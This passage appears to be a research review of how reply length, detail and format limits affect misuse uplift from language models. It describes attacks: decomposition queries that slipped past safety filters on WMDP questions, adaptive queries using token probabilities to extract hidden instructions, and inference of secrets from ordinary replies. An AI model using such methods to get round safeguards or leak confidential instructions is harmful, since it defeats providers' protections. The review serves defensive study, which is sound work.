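To test the measure, Glukhov and colleagues had a small model try to answer multiple-choice questions with help from a larger one that had safeguards. The larger model was Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. They tested two small models, Mistral 7B, which had no safety training, and a safety-trained Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The questions came from the biology and chemistry parts of the WMDP test. The researchers included only questions that a safety filter classed as unsafe, and they used the same filter to check everything sent to and from the larger model.

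The small model used either decomposition or a conventional attack that tries to get a direct answer past the safeguards. Each attempt typically took six exchanges. The researchers ran each question five times and recorded the probability that the small model gave to the correct option before and after the exchanges. The table gives the average leakage. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two methods were equally effective.

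| Small model | Subject | Decomposition | Conventional attack | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Biology | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.034 |
| Mistral 7B | Chemistry | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.317 |
| Llama 8B | Biology | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.0055 |
| Llama 8B | Chemistry | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.0004 |

Decomposition leaked more in all four comparisons, but the chemistry result for Mistral is not statistically significant. Mistral's biology result is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05 but not at 0.0125, the threshold set by a common correction for making four comparisons. Both Llama results are significant at either threshold. The samples were small, with 35 biology questions and 64 chemistry questions. The largest figure, 0.95, has a standard error of 0.22.

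The paper does not give the base of its logarithm, which makes the scores harder to interpret. For a question on which the small model started at 25%, equivalent to a blind guess, a score of 0.95 would mean that it ended at about 67% if the unit is bits, or about 81% if the logarithm is natural. A score of 0.43 would mean about 47% or 55%, respectively. Under either reading, six exchanges gave the small model substantial information but did not make it certain.

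The filters caught little of the decomposition attack. When Mistral asked the biology questions, they raised an average of 0.34 flags per attempt, compared with 1.15 for the conventional attack. Glukhov and colleagues suggested that decomposition did better because it can gain a little information from every exchange. The conventional attack needs a single reply that gets past the filters and answers a question they are meant to stop.

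Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on a larger scale for the conference version, using 126 biology, 283 chemistry and 335 cybersecurity questions, four target models and three attacking models. They added a second content filter. Decomposition again leaked more on average than the conventional attack. It also turned wrong answers into right ones more often, so the small models were not merely becoming more confident in answers they already favoured.

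Unlearning had cut one target model's overall WMDP score from 66% to 37.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. Decomposition worked about as well against this model as against the others. This is weak evidence against unlearning in general, because the model still answered 44% of the biology questions and 54% of the chemistry questions correctly. The researchers had also borrowed most of their settings from another model, since searching for the best ones would have taken too much computing power.

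Decomposition often failed too. Small models wrote sub-questions that made no sense without the original context, especially in cybersecurity. In chemistry, many of the original questions depended on a single fact that can't be deduced from other facts. Splitting such a question doesn't help an attacker, so a safeguard only has to recognise the direct request.

The experiment limited the number of exchanges but did not compare replies of different lengths, so it cannot show how much a length cap would have reduced the leakage. It also measured the small model's gain only over its first direct guess. Comparing against a small model that answered its own subquestions would show how much of the gain came from the larger model's knowledge and how much from working through the problem in steps.

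### What a provider would have to know

A researcher running a multiple-choice test has a list of forbidden questions, the correct answers and a small model whose probabilities are easy to read. A provider has none of these for real users. Unlike the counting bound, the condition would require the provider to list every question whose answer it wants to withhold and every answer that counts as dangerous. The guarantee doesn't cover dangers missing from that list, and a complete list would itself be a dangerous document.

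The provider would also have to know what users believe before they ask, which it usually cannot see. The theory therefore considers the worst case over a range of possible users. If the range is too narrow, it leaves out someone for whom the reply supplies the last missing information. Widening the range can raise the worst-case leakage but never lower it, and a higher worst case forces t down for everyone.

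Even with agreed lists, the quantities are hard to calculate. *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (2026), which applies similar measures to what attackers learn about a system's defences, notes that these information terms are difficult to estimate in real systems. In practice, researchers approximate them with substitute models and simulations, so any guarantee based on them depends on how accurate the approximations are.

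Other researchers have since varied the approach. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, found that attackers needed far fewer queries when a system showed probabilities or its reasoning as well as its answer. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) compares a system with a reference whose replies are safe, which avoids listing every forbidden answer but requires finding a reference known to be safe. The system may decline to answer, and its replies can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits more than the reference leaks, where R limits how much riskier than the reference the system may be. If R is 3, the limit is two extra bits.

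### Multiple choice and practical ability

Glukhov and colleagues acknowledged that experts in the relevant fields did not consider WMDP's questions and answers explicitly dangerous, even though safety filters flagged some of them. The flagged questions were also an unusual selection. The first experiment used 35, less than 3% of the 1,273 questions that *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning, reports for the biology part.

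*Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of removing dangerous material from training data, found that models could answer many of the biology questions without knowing the biology, by using shortcuts such as patterns in the answer options. Removing those questions left 868, about two thirds of the total. A small model that becomes more confident in the right option may therefore have learned less about biology than its score implies.

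The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used the chemistry part to assess a new model, and cautioned that differences in score do not directly establish differences in the ability to misuse chemistry. The test does not show whether a model can apply its knowledge to a task with many steps, so later benchmarks of decomposition use longer tasks.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt practical tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. One group could use only the internet, and the other could also use leading AI models with their safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance.

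The models may still have helped. People who used them did better on four of the five tasks, though not significantly so in statistical terms, and tended to get further through the procedures. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Low completion rates made a modest benefit hard to detect. The models also dated from mid-2025, so the result may not hold for newer ones.

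The trial's AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day and could ask for explanations of any length, yet many struggled to get accurate advice for their particular task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

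## A test of how much ten yes-or-no answers convey

In an experiment by Rinberg and colleagues, a stronger model answered ten yes-or-no questions from a small model on each problem, giving it at most ten bits of help. The experiment can distinguish between what the small model learned from the stronger one and what it gained by working through a problem in steps. Glukhov and colleagues could not make this distinction in their own work, which had a much looser output limit.

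### The set-up and the headline result

The small model was Claude Haiku 4.5 and the stronger one was Claude Opus 4.5, both made by Anthropic. Haiku first tried to solve a problem alone. It then wrote ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt, Opus answered them, and Haiku revised its solution. In a geometry problem about a folded sheet of paper, for example, Haiku had confused the fold with another line. Two of its questions revealed this mistake. Opus answered "no" to both, and Haiku then found the right length.

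The researchers used eight benchmarks. The five easier ones were GSM8K (school-level word problems), three parts of MATH (competition mathematics problems), and GPQA (multiple-choice science questions). The three harder ones were MBPP (short programming tasks), AIME (an American mathematics competition), and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields).

The main measure was the recovery rate, the share of problems that Haiku got wrong at first and right after the exchange. The main results cover only problems that Haiku failed and a stronger Claude model solved. Ten answers recovered 23% to 72% of these on the easier benchmarks and 7% to 38% on the harder ones. A full Opus solution to an AIME problem is about 1,083 tokens, or up to 18,000 bits, and ten bits is less than a thousandth of that maximum.

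The highest figure, 72%, comes from only 12 number theory problems and varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 15.7 percentage points. Haiku had solved 92.4% of all the number theory problems and Opus 92.8%, so there was hardly any gap to recover. The GPQA figure of 40% comes from 15 problems with four options each. Someone who knew that the first answer was wrong and guessed among the other three would recover a third of them.

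### When the small model answers its own questions

Writing ten questions and revising a solution gives Haiku more time on the problem, which might help even if nobody answered the questions. To control for this, Rinberg and colleagues had Haiku answer its own questions. The table shows the recovery rates in percent, averaged over three runs. The last column is for a version with 100 questions.

| Benchmark | Problems | Haiku answers 10 | Opus answers 10 | Opus answers 100 |
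|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 110 | 19.1 | 23.3 | 27.6 |
| MATH, algebra | 85 | 28.6 | 27.5 | 29.8 |
| MATH, geometry | 51 | 28.1 | 37.3 | 36.6 |
| MATH, number theory | 12 | 66.7 | 72.2 | 55.6 |
| GPQA | 15 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| MBPP | 44 | 36.4 | 37.9 | 35.6 |
| AIME | 34 | 10.8 | 6.9 | 9.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 206 | 6.5 | 7.9 | 7.6 |

Opus's answers helped most in geometry. On AIME and in algebra, Haiku did slightly better without them. Over all 557 problems, Haiku recovered about 107 by answering its own questions and about 118 with Opus's answers. Most of the reported gain therefore came from Haiku's extra work, and Opus's ten answers added about two percentage points.

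The control is the right comparison for misuse uplift, because anyone who has a small model can make it question itself. The headline figures instead measure Haiku's improvement over its first attempt.

The result was similar when another small model, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS-120B, replaced Haiku. Opus's answers raised recovery over the control on all seven benchmarks tested, but never by more than 2.2 points.

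Some recoveries may also be luck, because Haiku often gives different answers to the same hard problem. When it simply re-solved problems that all three Claude models had got right, it failed on 59% of those from AIME and 83% of those from Humanity's Last Exam. A second attempt may likewise correct a wrong answer by chance. The recovery rate also leaves out correct solutions that become wrong because of the exchange. On the other six benchmarks, a variant of the exchange with Opus did this to up to 11.3% of the solutions to problems all three models had got right, though never to more than the control did.

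### What the answering model had to work with

Rinberg and colleagues describe an important part of the set-up in two ways. They write in the main text that Opus could see the correct answer when it replied to Haiku's questions, but in an appendix with the same headline figures they write that it worked from its own solution.

A direct comparison of the two arrangements used a wider set of problems, including those Opus had failed. When Opus could see the correct answer, average recovery over the eight benchmarks was 26.6%, against 23.9% for the control. When it had to rely on its own solution, the advantage nearly disappeared, with recovery of 22.0% against 21.9%. The second arrangement also added a judge, a model that could end the exchange after five questions if it found Haiku's solution good enough. The judge often stopped too early, which may account for part of the drop. Still, the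 second arrangement is closer to real use, because someone who consults a strong model on an unsolved problem can't supply the correct answer first.

### How the questions failed

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities. Haiku could therefore in principle have asked about the number itself and recovered every AIME problem that Opus had solved, but it recovered only 7%.

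Haiku mostly asked whether the steps of its own solution were right. In 31% of the recovered problems, Opus answered "yes" to all ten questions. If Haiku had thought each "yes" 90% likely, ten of them would have given it only about 1.5 bits in total. In another 37%, most of the answers were "yes", but one or two questions exposed a mistake. In one word problem, Haiku asked whether "10 times more" meant adding ten times the amount, and found its mistake when Opus answered "no".

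The answers sometimes mattered little, as one of the printed examples shows. The problem is to find the total cost of some shopping, with tax on the non-food items. In its ninth question, Haiku asked whether its total of 16 dollars was right, which it was. Opus wrongly answered "no", and Haiku gave 16 as its final answer anyway.

The researchers saw two patterns when the exchange failed. In some cases, Haiku asked about every step of a solution that started from a wrong assumption, but never about the assumption itself, and Opus confirmed the steps. In others, Haiku was too confused to ask anything useful. This was most common in programming, where it asked about things like how to handle unusual inputs when the bug was elsewhere.

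Increasing the number of answers from Opus from ten to 100 raised the total recovered only from about 118 problems to 122. Recovery rose on three benchmarks, fell on four and stayed the same on one. By the counting bound, the 90 extra bits could have helped far more, so the channel's capacity was clearly not what limited Haiku. When Haiku answered 100 of its own questions itself, it recovered about 117 problems, nearly as many as with ten answers from Opus.

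Having Opus write the ten questions as well as answer them helped more, raising recovery to 51.5% on MBPP and 13.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, and to about 141 problems overall. However, a good question can itself be a hint, and Haiku read ten questions written by the stronger model, so it received far more than ten bits in this version.

### Why a better questioner might get more

Other experiments also suggest that poor questions limit what a model learns more than short answers do. *InteractComp* (2025) tests whether AI systems can answer ambiguous search questions by asking a simulated user for the missing details. The user replies only with "yes", "no" or "I don't know". OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 13.73% of the questions correctly with these replies, 25.71% when the user could reply in free text, and 67.88% when it had all the details from the start. Free-text replies therefore closed only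 about a fifth of the gap between yes-or-no replies and having all the details. For Claude Sonnet 4, they made almost no difference.

GPT-5 also asked the user fewer than two questions on average, even though it was allowed 20 rounds. When the researchers made it ask at least eight, its accuracy rose from 20% to 40%.

Developers can train models to ask better questions. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), training raised a model's score from 27.7% to 78.2% on recovering what a simulated user wanted. Most of the improvement vanished when the model could not ask questions, so most of it must have come from the questions. *Teaching AI agents to ask better questions by playing "Battleship"* (MIT News, 2026) reports that small models finished a version of the game in fewer turns than leading models after researchers taught them to weigh their options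 more carefully. Neither result concerns dangerous knowledge, but Rinberg and colleagues did not train Haiku to ask better questions.

Haiku had to write all its questions before it saw any answers, while a person trying to misuse a model can base each question on earlier answers and keep asking for months. On the other hand, Opus never refused to answer, and a model with safeguards might.

Rinberg and colleagues used harmless tasks with answers that a program could check, so they did not test dangerous knowledge or open-ended work such as planning a project. Haiku could often correct its own mistakes in mathematics because it already had the necessary knowledge. In a field where a small model lacks that knowledge, questioning itself would probably help less. The strong model's answers might then matter more, or the small model might not generate useful questions.

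Rinberg and colleagues take the second view of some problems. They argue that a small model that cannot calculate the first five decimal places of the square root of 17 could not get them through any series of yes-or-no questions. This claim is too strong, since 17 yes-or-no answers about the digits would be enough. But it fits the case where a model can only ask whether its own method is correct.

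### Compressed and rewritten replies

Rinberg and colleagues also measured how much of an ordinary reply is predictable. A language model can compress text by predicting each token and giving likely tokens short codes, which a receiver with the same model can decode. The researchers compressed real conversations between people and chatbots this way, then compared the compressed size with the size the text would have if every token were equally likely.

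A general-purpose model reduced the text to 18% of that size. The figure fell to 9% after the researchers trained small add-ons for particular topics. It was 5% for role-play and 11% for creative writing, so replies of the same length can differ about twofold in how much information they carry, which a cap measured in tokens does not account for.

In a further experiment, the researchers asked a model to rewrite its solutions to AIME and MBPP problems as briefly as possible while keeping enough information to infer the answer. The rewrites were about a quarter as long as the originals. A typical Haiku solution to an AIME problem shrank from about 2,100 characters to 590. The model mostly cut predictable wording such as "Step 1" and "Therefore". The remaining text was harder to compress, so the compressed size fell by only about half.

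This suggests that a moderate limit on length removes padding first. If a model can say in 150 words what it would otherwise say in 600, a cap of 200 words may remove almost none of the useful content. To reduce that content, a provider would have to set the limit well below the length of a good summary, which would also start to hurt legitimate users.

The rewrites passed a fairly lenient test, in which the researchers hid the final answer before the rewriting and checked whether the same model could recover it from the short version. They acknowledged that a person might find the short version harder to follow, and that it might give the answer away without preserving the reasoning. What counts as padding also depends on the reader. A beginner may be unable to carry out a step without an explanation that an expert could skip, so a length limit might hold back beginners more than one would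 expect from the compression figures.

A cap that cuts a reply off works differently, because the model has no chance to put the important part first. The same cut can leave a reply useful in one field and nearly worthless in another. In *Pay for Hints, Not Answers*, Dong, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave a small model only the opening of a larger model's reply and let it finish the solution. Even the shortest openings helped in mathematics. In programming, openings shorter than about 40% of the full reply did not reliably help, but longer ones brought a large gain.

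### Keeping the strongest model behind a weaker one

Rinberg and colleagues propose a system in which the most capable model's only output is yes-or-no answers to a weaker "gateway" model, which writes the full reply to the user. The system could have more layers, with stricter limits on more capable models.

The purpose is to protect model weights from theft. If the strongest model needs to send out only a few bits per request, a company can set a much lower limit on the data leaving its data centre. The gateway does not need to send its questions, because a copy of it inside the data centre can generate the same ones from the user's prompt. This works only if the gateway and its copy produce exactly the same text, which current systems do not guarantee. Otherwise, the company could send the questions in through a one-way link, which would leave the limit on outgoing data unchanged.

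Such a design would also restrict what users can get from the strongest model. Someone with a dangerous question would receive only ten bits from it, plus whatever the gateway could write on its own. But that person could ask again, and the gateway would need its own safeguards. Roy Rinberg wrote in a blog post, *Text compression can be used to help secure model weights* (2026), that the compression schemes are "not a safety mechanism" against dangerous queries.

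In the post, Rinberg and colleagues also describe the question-and-answer method as not ready for production. It works on only some problems, and a company would at least need to detect when it fails. They add that the layers are worthwhile only if danger increases with capability. If the gateway is already capable enough to be extremely dangerous, restricting the model behind it may add no benefit.

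## Experiments on reply length, detail and format

Few people would accept a chatbot that answers only yes or no, so more practical limits allow ordinary text but cap its length, keep it general, or hide extras such as token probabilities. Researchers have studied all of these, but no published experiment appears to vary a limit on reply length and measure the effect on misuse uplift. Most of the evidence about length comes from comparing replies that happened to differ in length.

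### Length as a guide to danger

In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) showed experts on chemical weapons 120 pairs of replies to harmful requests and asked which reply in each pair would better help someone carry out the task. The replies came from three models of different ability. Always choosing the longer reply agreed with the experts 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

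Longer replies were therefore more dangerous on average, but perhaps not because of their length. A more capable model may write replies that are both longer and more accurate. If so, the longer reply often came from the better model, and capping that model's replies might reduce the danger less than the 72% suggests.

Kaunismaa and colleagues used length as a baseline for judging two automated graders. One counts technical keywords that often appear in good answers. It agreed with the experts 75% of the time, or on about four more pairs in 120 than length did. The other is a language model that compares each reply with reference replies on three or four intermediate goals of the task, for accuracy, detail and whether the steps fit together. It agreed with the experts 88% of the time.

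The graders' scores differ partly because the comparison grader catches more mistakes. When the researchers had a model insert realistic mistakes into good replies, the comparison grader lowered its score for 50.9% of the replies and the keyword grader for only 10.5%. The keyword grader also rated published, expert-checked procedures for ordinary chemistry no higher than answers from the weakest of the three models. A longer reply has room for more useful steps but also for more mistakes, and in chemistry one wrong value can ruin a procedure, however detailed the rest is.

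The main experiment measured whether further training made an open model more capable, but the training might only have taught it to write longer replies. A longer reply has more chances to include a keyword, and the comparison grader tends to rate longer replies as more detailed, so both scores could have risen without any gain in ability. The researchers therefore added instructions that steered all the models towards a similar length and discarded replies that were much too long or too short. With these controls, an open model trained on harmless replies from a safeguarded model closed about 40% of the gap in harmful capability between itself and a stronger, unrestricted model.

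Length is an even weaker guide to harm among refusals. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, examined 998 refusals of 6 to 95 words, which a language model had scored for harm from 1 (safest) to 5. The correlation between length and harm was 0.208, so length accounted for only about 4% of the variation in the scores. The correlation also depends on only about 37 refusals, because the other 96.3% had the safest score.

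The refusals came from three versions of a small model. One that had learned to explain why a request was harmful wrote about 71 words on average, and one that had learned stock refusals wrote about 17. Both had a mean harm score of 1.09. Zhang and colleagues did not vary the length of these refusals, so the correlation cannot show whether length itself affects harm. In a separate check, they gave the grader a terse refusal and a padded one for each harmful request, and it rated both as safe.

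Some long replies add harmful content that the prompt did not ask for. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) had people rate the severity of violence, hate, self-harm and sexual content in 1,250 prompts and in the replies from GPT-4 and GPT-5.1, with content filters switched off. Only 40 replies (3.2%) were more severe than their prompts, but 32 of those answered prompts that the raters considered safe. For example, a one-sentence remark about a historical torture instrument drew a paragraph that confirmed the remark and then described the injuries the instrument caused.

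A one-sentence limit would probably have ended that reply after the confirmation. Such a limit might therefore prevent some accidental harm, although Hu and colleagues did not test one. The median reply was 221 tokens, about ten times the length of the median prompt. The potential benefit seems small, since 29 of the 32 replies reached only the lowest level of harm and the other three reached the middle level. Descriptions of violence are also a different problem from instructions that help someone commit it.

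*HauntAttack* (2025) found that how harmful a reply was depended more on whether the model recognised malicious intent than on the reply's length.

### Replies of about a hundred words

Two studies capped replies at about the length of a postcard, though neither was designed to test how well such a cap protects against misuse. In one test, Zhang and colleagues gave 520 harmful requests to an 8-billion-parameter model with no safety training and limited its replies to 100 tokens. A safety classifier labeled 92.5% of the replies unsafe. Another grader, which checked for harmful content that someone could act on, found at least moderately specific content in 27.5% of the replies and highly specific content in 6.5%.

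These figures may reflect a cap that left room for a harmful answer but not for much useful detail, or a small model that had little useful detail to give at any length. Running the same requests with a cap of 1,000 tokens would help distinguish between these explanations, but Zhang and colleagues used only one cap because they were comparing methods of safety training.

*Exploring the Secondary Risks of Large Language Models* (2025) found that risky extra detail remained common in several leading models' replies even when they were capped at 128 tokens, or about 96 words. The study measured how often such detail appeared, but not whether it would have helped anyone do something they could not otherwise do.

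To measure uplift, researchers would have to give several groups the same task and the same model, with a different cap on answer length for each group, and compare them with a group that had no model. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues compared people with and without AI, but did not limit the length of answers. A trial of several caps would probably need many more than its 153 participants, because results would differ less between neighbouring caps than between having a model and having none.

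Researchers could run the experiment more cheaply by using a weak model instead of people, as Rinberg and colleagues did when they tested yes-or-no answers. They would need questions on which the weak model lacks knowledge, and a grader that can detect when a long reply is wrong. The test would not show whether a person could carry out the instructions.

### Detectors that read a reply as it appears

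A length cap also affects other safeguards. Chatbots often show replies word by word, so a filter that waits for the complete text may act too late. A streaming detector instead estimates the risk after each token and can stop the reply partway.

Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, built a detector of this kind. It gives each token a risk q between 0 and 1, and combines them into a running total:

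risk after t tokens = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₜ)

The total risk never falls as a reply gets longer, and the detector raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold, usually 50%. Suppose the detector gives every token of a harmless reply a risk of 0.05%. The total is about 5% after 100 tokens and 39% after 1,000, and it passes 50% at token 1,386. A harmless reply can therefore set off the alarm just by being long. A longer harmful reply also gives the detector more chances to catch it.

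Garg and colleagues sorted safe replies by length into five equal groups. On one of two datasets, most of the false alarms from both their detector and an older one were in the group with the longest replies. The pattern on the other dataset was less consistent. The overall false alarm rate can therefore be much lower than the rate for people who ask for long answers.

Capping replies would reduce these false alarms, which would let the provider make the detector more sensitive. But the cap would also give the detector less text to judge, so it might miss a short harmful reply that it would have caught a few sentences later. For one combination of model and dataset, the detector caught 87% of harmful replies, and half of its detections came after at least 17% of the reply had appeared. In a 1,000-token reply, that would be 170 tokens, more than either of the two postcard-length caps would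 have allowed.

### Limits on detail

OpenAI's safe-completion training keeps answers on sensitive subjects general but does not cap their length. The model should leave out details such as step-by-step guidance, help fixing a failed attempt, sensitive data and ideas for wrongdoing. If a user states a clear intention to cause harm, the model should refuse even general information it would otherwise provide.

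Yuan and colleagues trained this behaviour in two stages. In the first stage, a model read the written safety policy for the subject, reasoned about it and wrote an answer. Another model discarded unsafe answers. The first model then learned from the remaining examples with the policy text removed, so that it would apply the policy without seeing it. In the second stage, the model answered further prompts and received a reward for each reply.

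Because the reward multiplies safety by helpfulness, a model gets a higher reward by leaving out dangerous detail. For example, a detailed answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness but 0.2 for safety gets a reward of 0.18, while a general answer that scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety gets 0.6. Suggesting a safe alternative also counts as helpful, so redirecting the user can get a higher reward than a bare refusal.

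The researchers ran a controlled comparison of two versions of a model that differed only in whether they had learned to refuse or to give safe completions. They also compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differed in their design, data and general ability as well. Each model replied four times to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. A language model judged whether each reply broke OpenAI's policy and rated the helpfulness of safe replies from 1 to 4.

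GPT-5 Thinking gave safe replies more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on prompts with unclear intent and by 10 points on malicious prompts. In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training also improved safety on prompts with unclear intent. Safety on malicious prompts stayed about the same overall but declined slightly in the category that covers illegal activity. The clearest benefit on malicious prompts was in helpfulness, which rose by more than one point because the model offered explanations and alternatives where the other version refused.

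Yuan and colleagues also had people compare the models' replies to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity. Three to five reviewers judged each pair without knowing which model had written which reply. They did not see OpenAI's policy, so they used their own idea of safety. The last column of the table leaves out ties.

| Model | Replies rated safe | Rated more helpful than the other model |
|---|---|---|
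| Controlled version, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled version, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

Limiting detail can therefore give users more useful answers than refusing does, with no apparent loss of safety. The reviewers had good records in office and professional work but were not required to be experts in the harms concerned. This matters because, as the chemical weapons study shows, someone without technical knowledge may not be able to tell a usable answer from one that a mistake makes unusable.

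### How harmful the remaining failures are

A limit on detail could make failures less serious as well as less frequent. To test this, Yuan and colleagues used 620 prompts related to biological risks, including some harmless ones that sounded dangerous. Among the replies that broke the policy, a grader rated 42.7% of o3's as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's (11.0% moderate and 3.7% high).

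These shares count only unsafe replies. Out of every 100 unsafe replies, about 15 from GPT-5 Thinking and about 43 from o3 were moderately or highly harmful. GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe replies to the biology prompts, so the total number of serious failures fell proportionally more than their share did.

It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the limit on detail. In the controlled comparison on the same prompts, safe-completion training raised helpfulness by about half a point but only matched refusal training on safety. GPT-5 Thinking's lower rate of unsafe biology replies may therefore be due in large part to its other differences from o3. The evidence on severity is stronger, because unsafe replies were also less severe in the controlled comparison, on both the biology prompts and the wider set.

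The severity grader estimated how bad the worst outcome would be and how likely it was. It did not compare what a user could do with and without the reply, so lower severity scores do not establish lower uplift. The researchers also graded each reply separately, so their results do not show how much detail someone could collect by asking for a general account of each part of a task.

Later tests have been less favourable. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) examined answers to questions that could serve good or bad purposes. General answers without operational instructions still had a high rate of unsafe content, which surprised the researchers. One possible reason is that a general answer can contain the one fact a user lacks, such as which of several approaches works. Another is that the graders applied a stricter standard than OpenAI does. In either case, a provider cannot assume that an answer is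 safe because it contains no instructions.

*DUAL-Bench* (2025) tested models that accept images as well as text, and found that they rarely gave safe completions. The GPT-5 family had the highest average rate, at 7.9%. The smallest GPT-5 model reached 12.9%, but its behaviour was the least stable when the researchers altered the inputs. Larger models generally behaved more consistently but still tended either to refuse or to comply in full.

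### Token probabilities and visible reasoning

A provider can also restrict what users see besides the answer. Some services show the probability the model assigned to each token, or the reasoning it wrote before answering. Kaneko and Baldwin measured how much this extra information helps attackers trying to make a model give a harmful reply, reveal a developer's hidden instructions, or reproduce text it has been trained to forget. Across seven models, attackers needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the answer, about a hundred when they also saw token probabilities, and a few dozen when they saw the full reasoning.

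Hiding the probabilities and reasoning would therefore make these attacks many times slower without changing the answer. However, some people use the reasoning to check whether an answer makes sense, and they could no longer do so. The benefit also depends on the attacker's method. Attackers who adapted each query to the previous reply could exploit the extra information, while those who only reworded their request needed far more queries and did not use the probabilities.

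An attacker who adapts each query has to wait for the previous reply, but even a thousand queries may not take long. At five seconds per reply, they would take about 83 minutes, while 30 queries would take two and a half minutes. Sending more queries mainly gives the provider more chances to notice the attack, especially if a monitor judges several requests together.

The success criteria were also fairly easy to meet. Kaneko and Baldwin counted a harmful reply as a success if a moderation tool placed it in any harmful category. Recovered hidden instructions and forgotten text had to score at least 0.80 on a standard measure of overlap with the original. A flagged reply could be vague or wrong, so getting useful help may take far more queries than getting a flagged reply.

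### A minimum number of queries

Kaneko and Baldwin also proposed a formula for the fewest queries an attacker could need. In it, I is the average number of bits that one reply reveals about the target, and ε is the chance of failure that the attacker will accept:

N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I

The formula cannot be right for a target with two possible values. If someone asks a truthful friend whether a coin landed heads, one reply reveals one bit, which is all they need. But with a 1% chance of failure, the formula requires log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, and therefore seven queries.

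The proof starts from Fano's inequality, which is valid. It requires the replies to supply at least as many bits of information as the user's initial uncertainty minus the uncertainty that remains if the user may occasionally be wrong. For the coin, that is one bit minus about 0.08 bits, so one query is enough. The proof then replaces this difference with log₂(1/ε), which does not follow.

Their version for a target with many possible values keeps the initial uncertainty in the calculation. If there are K equally likely values,

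N ≥ ((1 − ε) × log₂ K − 1) / I

For a million possible values and a 1% chance of failure, the numerator is about 18.7 bits. An attacker would need at least 19 replies if each reveals one bit, 38 if each reveals half a bit, or 188 if each reveals a tenth of a bit. For two possible values, the numerator is negative, so the formula gives no useful limit, although it correctly allows for a single query being enough.

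When every reply is a yes or a no, the simpler counting bound is slightly stronger, requiring 20 replies in the same example. The formula's advantage is that it depends on how much a reply reveals about the target, not on how much the reply could contain. A postcard-length reply can carry well over a thousand bits, so under the counting bound one such reply could be enough to reveal the target. If the provider could show that each reply reveals at most a tenth of a bit about the target, the formula would still guarantee that at least 188 queries are needed.

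However, this version's derivation assumes that the replies are independent of one another once the target is fixed, which may not hold when a user adapts each question to earlier answers. For example, suppose a code with 65,536 possible values is in one of 16 drawers, and a thief who wants to find both the drawer and the code can, at each step, either ask which drawer it is or look inside one. At first, asking about the drawer reveals four bits, while looking inside a random drawer reveals about 1.3 bits on average. With four bits as the maximum per step, the formula gives a minimum of five steps to learn all 20 bits, but the thief can do it in two by asking which drawer it is and then opening it.

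The formula still holds for such a user if I is the most that any reply could reveal, whatever the user has already learned. In the example, I would then be 16 bits, because opening the right drawer reveals the whole code. A provider would find this worst case much harder to establish than the average leak from a first question.

Kaneko and Baldwin's measurements do not depend on the formula. In all seven models, the number of queries needed by attackers who adapted their queries was close to inversely proportional to the estimated leakage per reply, so twice the leakage meant about half as many queries. Making the models' word choice less random reduced the leakage and increased the number of queries needed. Providers could therefore slow such attacks to some extent by making replies more predictable, without making them shorter.

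### Secrets carried by ordinary replies

Users can sometimes learn a secret from replies that never mention it. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) put a random number in the instructions to eight commercial models and told them to keep it private. All eight refused every direct request for the number. The researchers then collected replies to harmless requests and trained a separate program to infer the number from them.

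The program recovered every two-digit secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For four-digit secrets, it recovered the whole number 82% of the time from Claude and 44% from Gemini, compared with 0.01% for a random guess. For eight-digit secrets, it identified 41% of the individual digits in Gemini's secrets, compared with 10% by chance. It recovered no measurable information about secrets of four or more digits from two of the eight models, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano.

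These are the best results for each model across many kinds of request and several ways of reading the replies. Requests for lists of numbers leaked the most, and open-ended writing tasks leaked almost nothing. Every value in the two-digit test had also appeared in the program's training data, but only five of the 98 values in the four-digit test had, so memorisation cannot explain the four-digit result.

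Fairoze and colleagues suggest that the models leaked the number by avoiding it. The models that avoided it most generally leaked the most. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a long, strict confidentiality policy, the program identified 64% of the digits in two-digit secrets, but it did no better than chance when the model was given a brief instruction.

The length of a reply can also give information away. In a further test with requests from real users, a program that looked at reply length correctly inferred a one-digit secret 54% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6 and 41% for GPT-5.4, compared with 10% by chance. The accuracy hardly changed when the researchers removed every digit from the replies. A limit that lets replies vary from one to 100 words therefore leaves open a channel that a fixed length would close.

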